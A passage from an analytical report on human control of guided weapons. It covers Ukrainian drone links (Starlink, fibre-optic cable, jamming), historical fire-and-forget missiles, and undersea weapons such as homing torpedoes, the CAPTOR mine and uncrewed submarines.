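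The Hornet can send its video through Starlink, a mesh network or ordinary radio. With Starlink, the connection is again most vulnerable at the end of the flight. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* explains that sharp manoeuvres or steep dives can turn the antenna away from the satellites and break the connection, and that software then keeps the drone on course for the target its operator has already marked. Shumlianskyi says the cameras can lock on from 300 to 500 metres away and the drone dives at up to 200 kilometres an hour. At that speed, if the link fails at the moment of lock-on, nobody can call off the attack during the remaining flight of roughly five to nine seconds, even if there is no jammer nearby.

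*Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that, according to a defence source who spoke to Janes, Ukraine used that many Hornets against targets inside Russia in three months. But The Irish Times (2026) reported in August that Ukraine still lacked permission from Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, to use Starlink for strikes inside Russia. Unless the source was including occupied Ukrainian territory, many of these Hornets must have used other links or flown part of the way without a link.

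### When the provider cuts the link

On the night of October 13–14, 2026, Ukrainian drone crews using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began to lose contact with their aircraft. One soldier first blamed the weather, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026). His unit warned others in time to keep some drones on the ground, but other units lost drones worth millions of dollars. The cause was a new limit that disconnected the terminals above about 160 kilometres an hour. This ruled out jet-powered drones, according to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

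Slower drones had trouble too. EMPR's *Starlink Issues Cancel Ukraine Drone Missions* reported that Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps saw interruptions of 10 to 20 seconds at 110 to 120 kilometres an hour. A drone travels 300 to 670 metres during such an interruption, about the length of a Hornet's final dive.

Full speed returned on October 24, when Ukraine's defence ministry measured connections working above 400 kilometres an hour. It is still disputed who imposed the limit. Musk wrote on October 14 that the US government owned and controlled Starshield and decided any limits on it. President Trump said he hadn't ordered any, according to Krasnolutska in *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after disruptions to military ops*. Musk later claimed that SpaceX had simply enforced its own terms, according to Zoria (2026) in *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*.

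Musk had already cut off Ukrainian forces during an operation around Crimea in 2022, saying he feared nuclear escalation. The speed limit that stopped Russia's drones in early 2026 also affected Ukraine's. According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, a journalist from The Atlantic watched one unit lose contact with its drones above 80 kilometres an hour and ground them until it could re-register its terminals. SpaceX can restrict the service by speed, place or user, so it can decide which drones stay connected to their operators. Ukraine has no comparable network of its own to switch to.

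### Fibre-optic cable

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a spool of glass fibre behind it as it flies. The fibre carries the pilot's commands to the drone and video back to the pilot as pulses of light. Because there is no radio link, the enemy can't jam it or use its transmissions to find the drone or its crew. The cable also works just as well behind a hill or inside a building, which solves the problem that caused Jajcay's team to lose so many drones near the ground. Russian crews even land these drones beside supply roads and wait for a vehicle to approach.

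Accounts differ on whether Russia or Ukraine had fibre-optic drones first, partly because some count experiments and others count drones at the front. Kostiuk and colleagues say that Ukraine started experimenting in 2022 but struggled to increase production. Digi24's *O componentă esențială folosită pe frontul din Ucraina și-a dublat prețul* dates the first experimental use by both armies to late 2023. Russia was the first to use them on a large scale, from August 2024, against Ukrainian forces in its Kursk region. According to DroneXL (2026), Ukraine fielded its first model in December 2024. As late as July 2025, a Ukrainian captain said in The Dispatch's *Ukraine Scrambles to Catch Up on the Drone Front* that only certain units had fibre drones and that they were building their own.

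In Kursk, fibre-optic drones helped make Ukraine's position untenable. Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* says that Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles there than Russia did, an unprecedented ratio, and quotes a medic who said that logistics "just collapsed". But all of Ukraine's supplies came along one road from Sumy to Sudzha, which made Kursk unusually well suited to drones that can watch a road without interference. They would probably be less effective on a front with more supply routes.

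Ukraine caught up over the following year. The authorities approved more than 80 Ukrainian designs, and Denys Shmyhal, a former defence minister, said the front was receiving over 50,000 fibre drones a month, according to EMPR's *Ukraine Faces Optical Fiber Shortage*. The analyst Tatarigami estimated that fibre models made up 60 percent of Russian FPV drones in certain key sectors in 2026. That is close to the 70 percent reported for Ukraine's National Guard that September, but neither figure covers the whole front.

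Ranges have grown from 5–15 kilometres in 2024 to about 10–25 kilometres for most Russian models, and one Ukrainian unit has a drone that reaches around 40. Julian Röpke, a military analyst at the German newspaper Bild, said in 24 Канал's *Вони дуже маленькі* that Ukrainian officers had claimed some Russian drones could reach 65 kilometres. Kostiuk and colleagues mention similar reports. Such flights are probably still exceptional, because every kilometre of range adds weight.

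A coated fibre a quarter of a millimetre thick weighs roughly 70 grams per kilometre, going by the densities of glass and plastic. Twenty kilometres of it would weigh about 1.4 kilograms without the spool, and the drones Jajcay flew could lift only 1.5 kilograms of explosive. A fibre drone therefore needs a bigger airframe or a smaller warhead. Kostiuk and colleagues describe fibre drones as heavier, slower and harder to control than radio drones.

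The cable can also snag on a branch or a fence, especially if the pilot turns sharply or doubles back. If it breaks, the pilot loses video and control, and usually the drone. Soldiers can try to cut the cable, shoot the drone with shotguns or hang nets over roads. The nets work against small drones, but Russian crews have learned to send one drone to tear a hole and another to fly through it.

Cost became a serious problem for fibre-optic drones in 2026. *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement* (UA.News, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that drone-grade fibre rose from about $4 to nearly $30 a kilometre. The cable for a 30-kilometre flight can therefore cost almost $1,000, while a Starlink terminal costs about $300. One Ukrainian manufacturer had a contract at $5 a kilometre until its Chinese supplier told it to pay another $20 or take a refund.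 The boom in data centres has added to the fibre shortage. In Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones*, a drone maker advises fitting Starlink instead and says the pilot could then fly the drone from Kyiv.

Analysts at the Chinese bank Huatai Securities expect drone makers to need up to 146 million kilometres of fibre in 2026. That looks high, because Russia and Ukraine plan to build about 6.5 million FPV drones between them this year, and the forecast would allow 22 kilometres of fibre for every one, including those that use radio. Even a much lower figure would leave both armies dependent on China, which makes more than half of the world's fibre. Ukraine makes none, and its drones struck Russia's only fibre plant in the spring of 2025. Russia buys centrally and in bulk, while Ukraine's many manufacturers buy through intermediaries.

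### How much data does a decision need?

Most of these methods aim to preserve the full connection, with live video for the operator and continuous steering of the weapon. A person can still make some decisions over a link far too poor for that. The table below returns to the 11-kilometre flight towards a jammer beside the target, with equally powerful transmitters in open space. It assumes that every signal spreads over 10 megahertz, that the jammer covers the same band, and that the receiver needs a tenfold margin. The data rates are illustrative round numbers.

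| What the link carries | Direction | Data rate | Processing gain | Works until the drone is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live video | Drone to operator | 5 megabits/s | 3 dB | 5 km from the operator |
| A still image every 40 seconds | Drone to operator | 10 kilobits/s | 30 dB | at the target |
| Continuous steering | Operator to drone | 10 kilobits/s | 30 dB | 1 km from the target |
| A yes-or-no command every 2 seconds | Operator to drone | 80 bits/s | 51 dB | 100 m from the target |

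Live video fails before the drone is halfway to its target. Still images need one five-hundredth of the capacity and get through for the whole flight. The operator can steer until the last kilometre and can send a simple "attack" or "abort" until the last 100 metres. Real equipment would do worse, because hills block signals whatever the data rate and a jammer 100 metres away may well overload the receiver, but the links should still fail in the same order. Once steering fails, the drone has to fly itself, but a person can still stop it until "abort" no longer gets through.

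The Hornet's low-rate control channel would in principle suit such a command.

A decision made over a low-bandwidth link depends on how much information the link can carry and how quickly. A still image that takes 40 seconds to arrive is adequate for an attack on a bridge, but a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour will have moved more than 500 metres by then, and an ambulance may have pulled up behind it. Designers could save more capacity by sending only the software's label for an object, such as "truck", but the operator would then be approving the machine's description of a target without having seen it.

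### Which missions can stay connected?

Fibre-optic cable gives a pilot live video and full control until impact against a single target within about 25 kilometres, or 40 with a few models. It works best in open country and streets. Woodland is harder because branches catch the cable. Kostiuk and colleagues found that ground robots lose Starlink under foliage, so satellite links are a poor substitute there.

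When a target is beyond the reach of cable, the drone's need for a connection depends largely on whether the target moves. Mölling, in *Starlink-Störungen in der Ukraine*, contrasts a refinery with a military transporter. Planners can store the refinery's coordinates and the route before launch, so the drone needs no pilot on the way. A transporter moves after a reconnaissance drone finds it and before an attack drone arrives, and the attack drone may never find it without new images or commands. Hunting vehicles 100 kilometres behind the front therefore requires satellite access or a chain of relays, and even then the pilot may lose contact in the final dive.

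Even a perfect connection would not solve the separate problem of having too few operators. According to Euromaidan Press, Russia launches about 10,000 FPV drones a day, and each one needs a pilot's full attention throughout its flight, whether it flies by cable or radio. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and wants each operator to handle several drones at once.

The opponent matters as much as the equipment. Against a force with few jammers, ordinary radio is usually enough. Russia and Ukraine can both jam radio along the front and shoot down relays, but each has had to get its best satellite link from a foreign company, by request or by deception. A state that could jam or destroy satellites, or put enough pressure on their owner, could cut every drone's long-range connection at once.

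## How did earlier weapons cope with a cut or missing link?

Opponents have been cutting the links of guided weapons since the Second World War. In the summer of 1943 the German air force began using two types of bomb that an operator steered by radio from the aircraft that had dropped them. The Fritz X was a heavy armour-piercing bomb meant for large warships. The Hs 293 was a small rocket-boosted glider meant for merchant ships and lighter naval vessels. The operator watched a flare or light in the bomb's tail and steered to keep it lined up with the target.

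On September 9, 1943, two Fritz X bombs sank the *Roma*, the flagship of the Italian fleet, as it sailed to join the Allies. The attack killed 1,393 people, according to *Fritz X* (Cox, 2018). Off Salerno, where Allied troops landed the same day, nearly half of the guided bombs hit a ship or came close enough to damage one, according to the US Navy magazine *C.I.C.* (1945).

### The first jamming contest

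The first Allied jammers transmitted at the wrong frequency, around 20 megahertz. According to the magazine, they seemed to improve morale but did not affect the bombs. The US Navy then sent two destroyer escorts to the Mediterranean with receivers that covered most of the radio spectrum. On November 6, their crews recorded signals at 48 to 50 megahertz just as lookouts saw bombs being launched. The crews rebuilt their jammers to match. During a heavy raid on November 26, sailors on deck reported that several bombs went out of control.

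The jammers were on or near the target, as they usually are against FPV drones today, and were more powerful than the German transmitters. Lutz (1944), in *General Instructions for Guided Missile Countermeasure Systems*, put the German transmitter at less than 30 watts, while the newest American jammers produced up to 1,000. At full power and equal distance, their signal would have been more than 30 times stronger. German designers had anticipated some of this, so the bomb's antenna favoured signals from above, where the aircraft was, and crews could choose from about 20 frequencies. They also seem to have switched on extra transmitters as decoys whenever they dropped a bomb. The bomb's flight lasted less than a minute, so the Navy trained its operators to find the right signal and start jamming within 15 seconds.

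Lutz, an engineer at the US Naval Research Laboratory, described two ways to defeat the link. A jammer could block the bomb's receiver, but the German operator might regain control as soon as the blocking stopped. It could also imitate the control signal and send the bomb off course. A short burst of false signal might be enough, because the operator would have little time to correct the error.

It is hard to establish how well any of this worked, for much the same reason that Ukraine's figures are unreliable. C.I.C. reported that no guided bomb hit a ship in any convoy with a jammer escort during the spring and early summer of 1944. But Lutz had warned that March that many Hs 293s were defective, and that a crew could easily see one fall out of control and wrongly credit the jammer. A working bomb was probably about as likely to hit at Anzio, in early 1944, as it had been at Salerno. Jamming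 seems to have made a clear difference only after April. Off southern France in August, about one bomb in 20 hit a ship.

German engineers responded by designing a version of the Hs 293 that trailed wires back to the aircraft, which would have made it a forerunner of the fibre-optic drone. It never entered service, though armies later adopted wire for anti-tank missiles. The V-1 flying bomb and the V-2 rocket had no operator link, so the Allies had nothing to jam. But the National WWII Museum describes these weapons as landing in a general area. That was accurate enough to bomb a city but not to hit a ship.

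### Locking on before and after launch

To hit a moving target without a link, a weapon needs a seeker, a sensor that steers it towards an object. An early example was the American Bat, a glide bomb that used its own radar to home in on ships in 1945. Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defence, traces American weapons of this kind from the 1940s onwards in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*. He calls them "fire-and-forget" munitions because they complete the attack without further help. Most cannot be recalled. That was also true of arrows and artillery shells, as Scharre and Horowitz (2015) point out in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, and the ability to redirect a weapon in flight is fairly recent.

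How much the person firing such a missile decides depends on when the seeker locks on. With lock-on before launch, the pilot chooses a particular object, and the seeker is already tracking it when the missile leaves the aircraft. The missile then follows that object. An FPV drone that locks onto a truck its pilot has marked works similarly, except that it locks on late in the flight.

If the target is beyond the seeker's range, the missile has to lock on after launch. It flies to a point in space, turns on its seeker and homes in on something that matches its settings. Scharre and Horowitz use the example of a pilot attacking aircraft too far away to see. The pilot knows only what radar shows, their speed and altitude, and whether they answer an electronic request to identify themselves. The missile may carry no information about the particular aircraft the pilot wants to hit.

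The pilot can still choose the target by controlling what the seeker will find. If the missile turns on its seeker close to the enemy aircraft and searches a narrow area only briefly, it should be able to detect only the intended aircraft. Much of this safeguard depends on tactics and training, so a missile's technical specifications can't show whether a person has chosen its target. It also depends on the pilot being right about which aircraft are there. If an airliner is flying where the pilot expects a bomber, the missile may well attack it.

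With some weapons, people choose a group of targets and the weapon selects individual targets within it. The CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small munitions over a formation of armoured vehicles, and each can find and attack a vehicle by itself. Work gives the ideal area for one bomb as 1,500 by 500 feet (about 460 by 150 metres), small enough for a pilot to have a good idea of what is in it.

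### A long flight to a moving ship

The Tomahawk anti-ship missile, which the US Navy introduced in 1982, had a range of several hundred miles and flew at about three-quarters of the speed of sound. A ship could therefore move a long way before the missile arrived. If the ship's speed is v and t is the time since anyone last knew its position, it could be anywhere within a circle of area:

A = π·(v·t)²

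Doubling the time makes the area four times larger. If there are n other ships per square kilometre, scattered at random, the chance that the circle contains none of them is e^(−n·A). The table uses this formula for a missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour and a ship moving at 55 kilometres an hour (about 30 knots), with illustrative densities of one other ship per 1,000 square kilometres in busy waters and one per 100,000 in open ocean.

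| Distance to target | Age of last known position at launch | Area the target could be in | Chance of no other ship, busy waters | Chance of no other ship, open ocean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 km | None | 24 km² | 98% | Over 99% |
| 450 km | None | 2,400 km² | 9% | 98% |
| 450 km | 1 hour | 21,400 km² | Almost 0% | 81% |

A person who fires the missile at a ship 45 kilometres away has in effect chosen that ship. At 450 kilometres in busy waters, other ships will probably be in the area, and the missile may reach one of them first. In open ocean, a 450-kilometre shot is nearly as selective as the short one, provided the Navy knows where the target is at launch.

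Real searches don't cover the whole circle evenly, and the Tomahawk had some means of telling ships apart. It flew a winding course, listened for ships' radar transmissions and used its own radar to lock on, according to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, an online reference. Its guidance was very similar to the shorter-range Harpoon's. Lipton (2023) reports that Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official and co-author of the 2015 paper, classes weapons like Harpoon as having "limited autonomy" and compares them to a police dog sent after a suspect. Yet Scharre and Horowitz put the anti-ship Tomahawk among the few weapons that selected their own targets. The two missiles differed less in their seekers than in how they searched, because the Tomahawk's longer flight left more doubt about where the target would be and its search pattern was meant to cover that area.

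CIMSEC (2024), a forum for naval analysts, argues that a target ship's movement after a missile is launched usually matters little, because the ship will probably still be within the area that one seeker can search. It names the Tomahawk as an exception because that missile's flight is long.

The Navy never fired the anti-ship Tomahawk in combat. The U.S. Naval Institute attributes its short career to the fleet's inability, at the time, to identify and target ships at such distances. The Navy removed it from its warships in 1994, according to CSIS. Later Tomahawks have a satellite link that lets a person redirect them in flight, and DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, has described plans to give them an anti-ship role again. Operators can use the link to correct an out-of-date choice of target, but an opponent could try to jam it.

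### Brimstone's search area

The British Brimstone missile can lock on to vehicles after launch. In direct mode, the pilot selects a target with the aircraft's sights. In indirect mode, the pilot can't see the target, and the missile searches a pre-programmed area, sometimes called a "kill box". Its radar produces detailed images, and according to CSIS, recognition software uses them to identify vehicles to strike.

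According to a briefing to the Precision Strike Association (2006), the crew can set the target's position, where the search starts and stops, when the missile destroys itself, and how it attacks. Army Technology adds that a crew worried about unintended damage can prevent the missile from searching until it has passed a given point. The missile could then fly over friendly troops without looking for targets among them.

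With these settings, a person chooses the place and the missile selects the vehicle. This delegates little if reconnaissance has just found a tank column in the box and nothing else is nearby, but much more if the crew firing the missile only suspects that tanks are there. The missile cannot detect that a vehicle's crew is trying to surrender, or that refugees have reached the same road.

After experience in Afghanistan, Britain added laser guidance to Brimstone so that a spotter could mark a particular target when civilians or friendly troops were close by. The laser needs no radio link to the missile, but someone has to see the target and keep the beam on it. The manufacturer's *Brimstone datasheet* (MBDA, 2025) still lists the older fire-and-forget mode alongside two that use the laser.

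The United States tested a weapon with a much larger search area, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), but decided not to field it. LOCAAS was meant to find mobile missile launchers that fired and then hid. It could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles, more than 2,000 times the area suited to a CBU-105, and would attack anything that matched its library of targets. Work says that the tests were successful but that Pentagon leaders considered the risk of hitting the wrong target too high, especially as the search grew wider or longer. A data link would have let someone check the target, but it would also have raised the cost and created a new weakness in combat.

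### Homing in on a radar

Anti-radiation weapons home in on the radio energy from an enemy radar. German engineers tried this late in the Second World War with the BV 246 glide bomb. Of the ten test weapons, two were extremely accurate and eight failed, according to AirVectors' *Smart Munitions of World War 2*. Later examples include the American HARM and British ALARM missiles and the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition.

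A radar that guides air-defence missiles has to transmit to work. Its frequency, the length and spacing of its pulses and the movement of its beam form a pattern that a seeker can compare with a stored list. Camouflage doesn't hide this pattern, and the seeker can detect it from much further away than a camera could recognise a vehicle. Civilians have no use for such a radar, so a good match is strong evidence that the transmitter is military. Even so, the list has to exclude airport, ship and weather radars, and two opposing armies may own the same model.

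The signal identifies the radar but not what stands next to it. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its directive on autonomous weapons, explained the problem to Schneider in an interview in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot fires at what seems to be a legitimate radar, the missile turns on its seeker some distance later, and nobody supervises it after launch. The missile would home in on the signal even if the radar were on the roof of a school or a hospital, so the pilot, or whoever planned the mission, has to check for that beforehand.

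A radar crew can also switch off its transmitter. This affects an anti-radiation missile much as jamming affects a piloted drone, because the missile loses the signal that was steering it. Switching off also achieves part of the attacker's aim, since a silent radar can't guide anything. A HARM can continue towards the place where it last detected the signal. This follows the pilot's original choice of target, but the missile becomes less accurate and, if the radar has driven away, may hit whatever is near its old position.

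ALARM could also climb, open a parachute and hang in the air until a radar transmitted again. The Harpy searches a wide area and needs no particular radar as a target at launch. Waiting makes it harder for a radar crew to escape by switching off briefly, but it weakens the connection between the person's decision to launch and the target. The next radar to transmit may not be the one that prompted the launch, and people may have moved close to it since the launch.

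For this reason, Horowitz calls a missile fired at a known radar semi-autonomous, while he and Scharre treat the Harpy as a weapon that selects its own targets. In 2015 they believed it was the only loitering munition in service that did so. Watts and Bode have since listed the Israeli Harop and Taiwan's Chien Hsiang with the Harpy under anti-radiation systems in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*.

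### How far do the precedents reach?

Work concludes from this history that autonomous functions have proved effective, reliable and safe in combat. The record is much stronger for weapons that home in on a target or group that a person has chosen than for weapons that search for their own targets. The anti-ship Tomahawk never saw combat, and neither LOCAAS nor Tacit Rainbow, an American loitering weapon designed to attack radars, entered service.

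Supporters of these weapons can reasonably reply that accuracy is also a form of control. In the bombing of Germany, half of all American bombs fell more than 3,300 feet (about a kilometre) from the target, so an airman who chose a factory was in practice choosing a whole district. Scharre and Horowitz argue that guided weapons have given people more control over the use of force, which is surely true of a missile that reliably hits the building its operator picked. The argument is weaker for a weapon that accurately hits something its operator didn't know was there.

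Machine target selection is therefore decades old, but designers and commanders relied on conditions that made a wrong choice unlikely. An air-defence radar has a distinctive signal. If a missile searches for only a few seconds, its surroundings have little time to change. A warship in open ocean may have no other ship near it, and undersea weapons depend even more on empty surroundings. One of these conditions can partly make up for the lack of another. For example, the Harpy may search for a long time over land, but its target has a distinctive signal.

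By this standard, earlier weapons provide good precedents for the Hornet's short final dive onto an object its operator has marked, but far weaker ones for a drone that loses its link earlier and then searches a road for trucks. Armies and civilians drive similar trucks on the same roads, and camera images provide nothing as distinctive as a radar signal to tell them apart.

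## Why do undersea weapons act without an operator?

Undersea weapons act without an operator mainly because seawater blocks nearly all radio. Jamming can cut a drone pilot's radio link, but a submerged torpedo or mine has no such link even without jamming. Since 1943 navies have therefore used weapons that home in on a target by sound, and some of these also choose the target.

### What gets through seawater

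Salt water conducts electricity, so a radio wave passing through it sets up small currents that absorb the wave's energy. Aman, Al-Kuwari and colleagues (2022), in *Underwater and Air-Water Wireless Communication*, give the rate of absorption in seawater as:

α = √(π·f·μ·σ)

Here f is the frequency in hertz, μ is the water's magnetic permeability and σ is its conductivity. Over d metres, the wave's amplitude shrinks by a factor of e^(−α·d). In seawater of typical conductivity (4 siemens per metre), a 10-kilohertz signal loses about 3.5 decibels per metre. At 100 megahertz, still below the usual FPV control frequencies, the loss is about 345 decibels per metre. That reduces the signal's power by a factor of more than 10³⁴ in one metre, which no transmitter could make up for.

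Navies therefore talk to submarines at very low frequencies. Radio waves of 3 to 30 kilohertz reach a depth of about 20 metres, according to *CDMA for Underwater Acoustic Communication* (2021), but can carry only slow text. Submarines can't reply at these frequencies because they have no room for the huge transmitting antenna. The US Navy also transmitted at 76 hertz, using antennas tens of kilometres long in Wisconsin and Michigan, until it closed the system in 2004. These signals reached submarines at their normal operating depth, but they carried only a few characters a minute. That was too slow to steer a torpedo, and the Navy could do little more with it than tell a crew to come up and use a faster link.

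Light carries data much faster but doesn't go far. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) puts blue-green light at up to 10 megabits a second over 100 metres, which is enough for live video. But 100 metres is shorter than a frigate, and murky water reduces the range.

A submarine can also come up and raise an antenna, or float one on a buoy, to use ordinary radio or satellites. This makes the submarine easier for an enemy to find, and the connection lasts only while the antenna is above the water.

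### How slow is sound?

Sound is the only wireless signal that carries useful amounts of data for kilometres underwater. It travels at about 1,500 metres a second, so a message takes about 13 seconds to cover 20 kilometres. Radio in air covers the same distance in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. While an "abort" command is on its way, a torpedo moving at 50 knots (26 metres a second) travels about another 340 metres. If the operator first has to wait for a report from the torpedo, the torpedo travels almost 700 metres between sending the report and receiving the command.

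The data rate falls with distance because seawater absorbs high-frequency sound much faster than low-frequency sound. Aman and colleagues use a formula that gives a loss of about 1.2 decibels per kilometre at 10 kilohertz and 17 at 50 kilohertz. Over 20 kilometres, the loss is about 24 decibels at the lower frequency and roughly 350 at the higher one. Long links therefore have to use low frequencies, where there is little bandwidth. *A Survey on Underwater Acoustic Sensor Networks* (2017) gives a bandwidth of 10 kilohertz for links of 1 to 10 kilometres, but less than 1 kilohertz at 1,000 kilometres.

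*An Asynchronous Triggered MAC Protocol for Underwater Acoustic Networks* (2026) describes a modem that its developers tested in lakes and coastal waters. The table compares the modem's data rates with those in two surveys. The last column gives the time needed to send a 400-kilobit still image at each rate. A radio link running at 10 kilobits per second could send the same image in 40 seconds.

| Distance | Data rate | Source | One-way delay | Time to send a still image |
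|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 1.5–50 kilobits/s | Aman and colleagues | 0.3 s | 8 s to 4 min |
| 1–5 km | About 20 kilobits/s | *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* | 0.7–3 s | 20 s |
| Up to 5.5 km | 1 kilobit/s | *An Asynchronous Triggered MAC Protocol for Underwater Acoustic Networks* | Up to 4 s | 7 min |
| 5–100 km | About 10 kilobits/s | *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* | 3–67 s | 40 s |
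| 28–120 km | 0.6–3 kilobits/s | Aman and colleagues | 19–80 s | 2–11 min |

The figure of 10 kilobits a second at up to 100 kilometres looks too high, because the same survey elsewhere gives only tens to hundreds of bits a second for the low frequencies used over long distances. The small research vehicles in *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (2025) exchange 30 bytes every 4 seconds, or 60 bits a second, and would need almost two hours to send the image. Their operator can still abort a mission through an acoustic beacon, because an abort command needs only a few bits. An operator could veto a weapon's attack in the same way, but would have little basis for doing so without a picture.

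Anyone with an underwater microphone can also hear an acoustic message. *Hierarchical Edge Computing in SAGSIN* (2026), a paper on marine sensor networks, estimates that transmitting over several kilometres takes tens of watts. A submarine that depends on silence therefore has good reason not to transmit.

### Torpedoes that home in on sound

The first American homing torpedo, the Mark 24 or "Fido", entered service in March 1943. An aircraft dropped it near a submerged submarine, and it circled at a set depth until its four hydrophones (underwater microphones) picked up a strong enough sound at about 24 kilohertz, then steered towards the sound.

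Fido couldn't tell one submarine from another, so control depended on where and when the aircrew dropped it. It ran for only about 10 minutes and 3.7 kilometres. If it rose above a depth of 12 metres, it went back to circling, which kept it from attacking surface ships. Allied aircraft launched 204 of these torpedoes at submarines and sank 37, a success rate of 18 percent, compared with 9.5 percent for depth charges dropped from aircraft.

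Germany's T5 torpedo, which had its first combat success that September, homed in on the ships escorting Allied convoys. According to NavWeaps, an online reference on naval weapons, its designers tuned it to around 24.5 kilohertz to match the propeller noise of an escort moving at 10 to 18 knots. The Allies responded by towing a noisemaker called Foxer several hundred metres behind the ship. Foxer was louder than the propellers, and a T5 would circle it until the torpedo ran down. The T5 had no operator link to jam, but the Allies could still deceive its sensor. Foxer also interfered with the escort's own sonar, much as Ukrainian jammers sometimes bring down Ukrainian drones.

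### A wire back to the crew

A wire restores some of the control that an operator loses underwater. German engineers introduced a wire-guided torpedo, the T10 Spinne, in 1944, though NavWeaps calls the results unsatisfactory. American engineers copied the guidance system after the war and combined it with a homing torpedo. Britain's Spearfish still uses a wire, and Germany's DM2A4 has used fibre-optic cable since 2004, about two decades before fibre-optic drones became common in Ukraine.

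The crew can steer the torpedo through the wire using the submarine's sonar, which is much larger than the torpedo's. They can also redirect it or call off the attack. The torpedo's sonar usually takes over near the target. If the wire breaks before then, or the crew cuts it to reload the tube or get away, the torpedo can continue with its own sonar.

As with an FPV drone, losing the link early matters more than losing it late, because a torpedo that hasn't yet locked on to its crew's target has to search for it and may find something else. These weapons can travel 50 kilometres or more, which takes over half an hour at 50 knots, so much can change on the way. The American Mark 48 can also turn and attack again after a miss, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. The second attack still follows the crew's decision only if the torpedo finds the same ship again.

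### The mine that launched a torpedo

The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, short for "encapsulated torpedo" and in service from 1979 to 2001, delegated far more of the attack decision to the weapon. It was a homing torpedo inside a casing anchored to the seabed, with sensors that compared passing sounds with the signatures of different vessels. If the mine classified a sound as a hostile submarine, it released the torpedo. It was meant to ignore surface ships and friendly submarines. The Navy hoped to use a barrier of CAPTORs between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom to stop Soviet submarines in a war.

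People decided where and when to lay the mine, but nobody approved the individual attack. That is target selection by the weapon, though the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons exempts mines. A CAPTOR's torpedo had a range of about 7.3 kilometres, so a single mine could cover a circle of:

π × 7.3² ≈ 167 km²

CAPTOR could search about as large an area as LOCAAS, the land-attack weapon that Pentagon leaders rejected as too risky, and it could stay active for weeks or months instead of the length of one flight. The Navy could accept this because far fewer things in deep water sound like a submarine than look like a missile launcher on land.

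No public record shows a CAPTOR attacking an enemy submarine, so its long service is weak evidence that it would have attacked the right targets in a war. The US Navy has since returned to the idea with Hammerhead, a mine that works in the same way. It plans to lay Hammerheads from uncrewed submarines, so there may be no one aboard the vessel that lays the mine or involved when the mine fires.

### Torpedoes on uncrewed submarines

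On September 13, 2026, the British uncrewed submarine Excalibur fired an American Mark 48 torpedo on a test range in Scotland. Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026) reports that neither country had launched a torpedo from an uncrewed undersea vessel before. Excalibur is 12 metres long and carried the torpedo under its hull. Szondy's *US and UK achieve historic first with drone submarine torpedo launch* (2026) reports that the weapon was an exercise torpedo.

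The trial mainly tested whether the torpedo and the submarine would work together mechanically, electrically and in software. Shephard Media's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements* says Excalibur had a special management system to fire and control the torpedo. But Military Times' *Royal Navy successfully launches US Mk 48 torpedo from uncrewed submersible* (2026) and Naval Today don't say who gave the order to fire, how it reached the vessel, or whether anyone could have stopped the torpedo afterwards. Both report that the next phase, Project CUTLASS, will work on "command and control architectures" using the Dive-XL, an uncrewed submarine from the American company Anduril. How people would control an armed uncrewed submarine therefore seems unsettled, or at least unpublished.

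Remote control is possible in some conditions. Excalibur can operate autonomously or under remote control, and in 2025 a command centre in Australia controlled it in British waters from about 10,000 miles away, according to TechRadar's *US Navy puts its Mk 48 torpedo on British robotic submarine*. Because radio can't reach a deeply submerged vessel, a link over that distance needs an antenna at the surface, on the vessel, a buoy or a relay.

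An armed uncrewed submarine could come up, send a report and wait for permission to fire. This would keep a person in charge of target selection, but it would take time and make the submarine easier to detect. If the submarine stayed deep, it would have to attack on permission given earlier, or not attack at all.

An uncrewed submarine still needs an outside communications link for a person to control its wire-guided torpedoes, because the wire leads only to the submarine's computer. On a crewed submarine, the wire leads to people who can hear the sonar and change their minds.

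### Does the comparison with land hold?

The case for delegating attack decisions to undersea weapons is strongest in deep water, because the depth rules out ordinary shipping and almost no civilians travel in submarines. Engines and propellers also give a vessel a distinctive sound. A drone searching a road in Ukraine for trucks has none of these advantages, and civilians may be driving on the same road.

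Sound identifies a type of vessel more readily than its owner. Greece and Turkey, for example, both operate German-designed Type 209 submarines. Modern submarines are also very quiet, so a weapon may have only a faint or partial signature to compare with its library. Navies can reduce the risk to their own submarines by keeping them out of areas where such weapons are active, but they can't direct a neutral country's submarines. A mistake could kill a whole crew and, if the submarine belonged to a nuclear-armed state, start a much larger war.

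The case is weaker near the surface. The Mark 48 can attack ships as well as submarines, and neutral merchant ships use many of the waters where navies would fight. Some torpedoes find a ship by following its wake, the trail of bubbles and disturbed water behind it. Wake homing is hard to jam, but a torpedo can be drawn away by another ship that crosses the wake. That ship may be a cargo ship, which the torpedo could then target even though its engines sound nothing like a warship's.

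Long deployments make even a rare error more likely. If a weapon wrongly attacks a fraction p of the harmless vessels that pass it, the chance of at least one wrong attack after n passages is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

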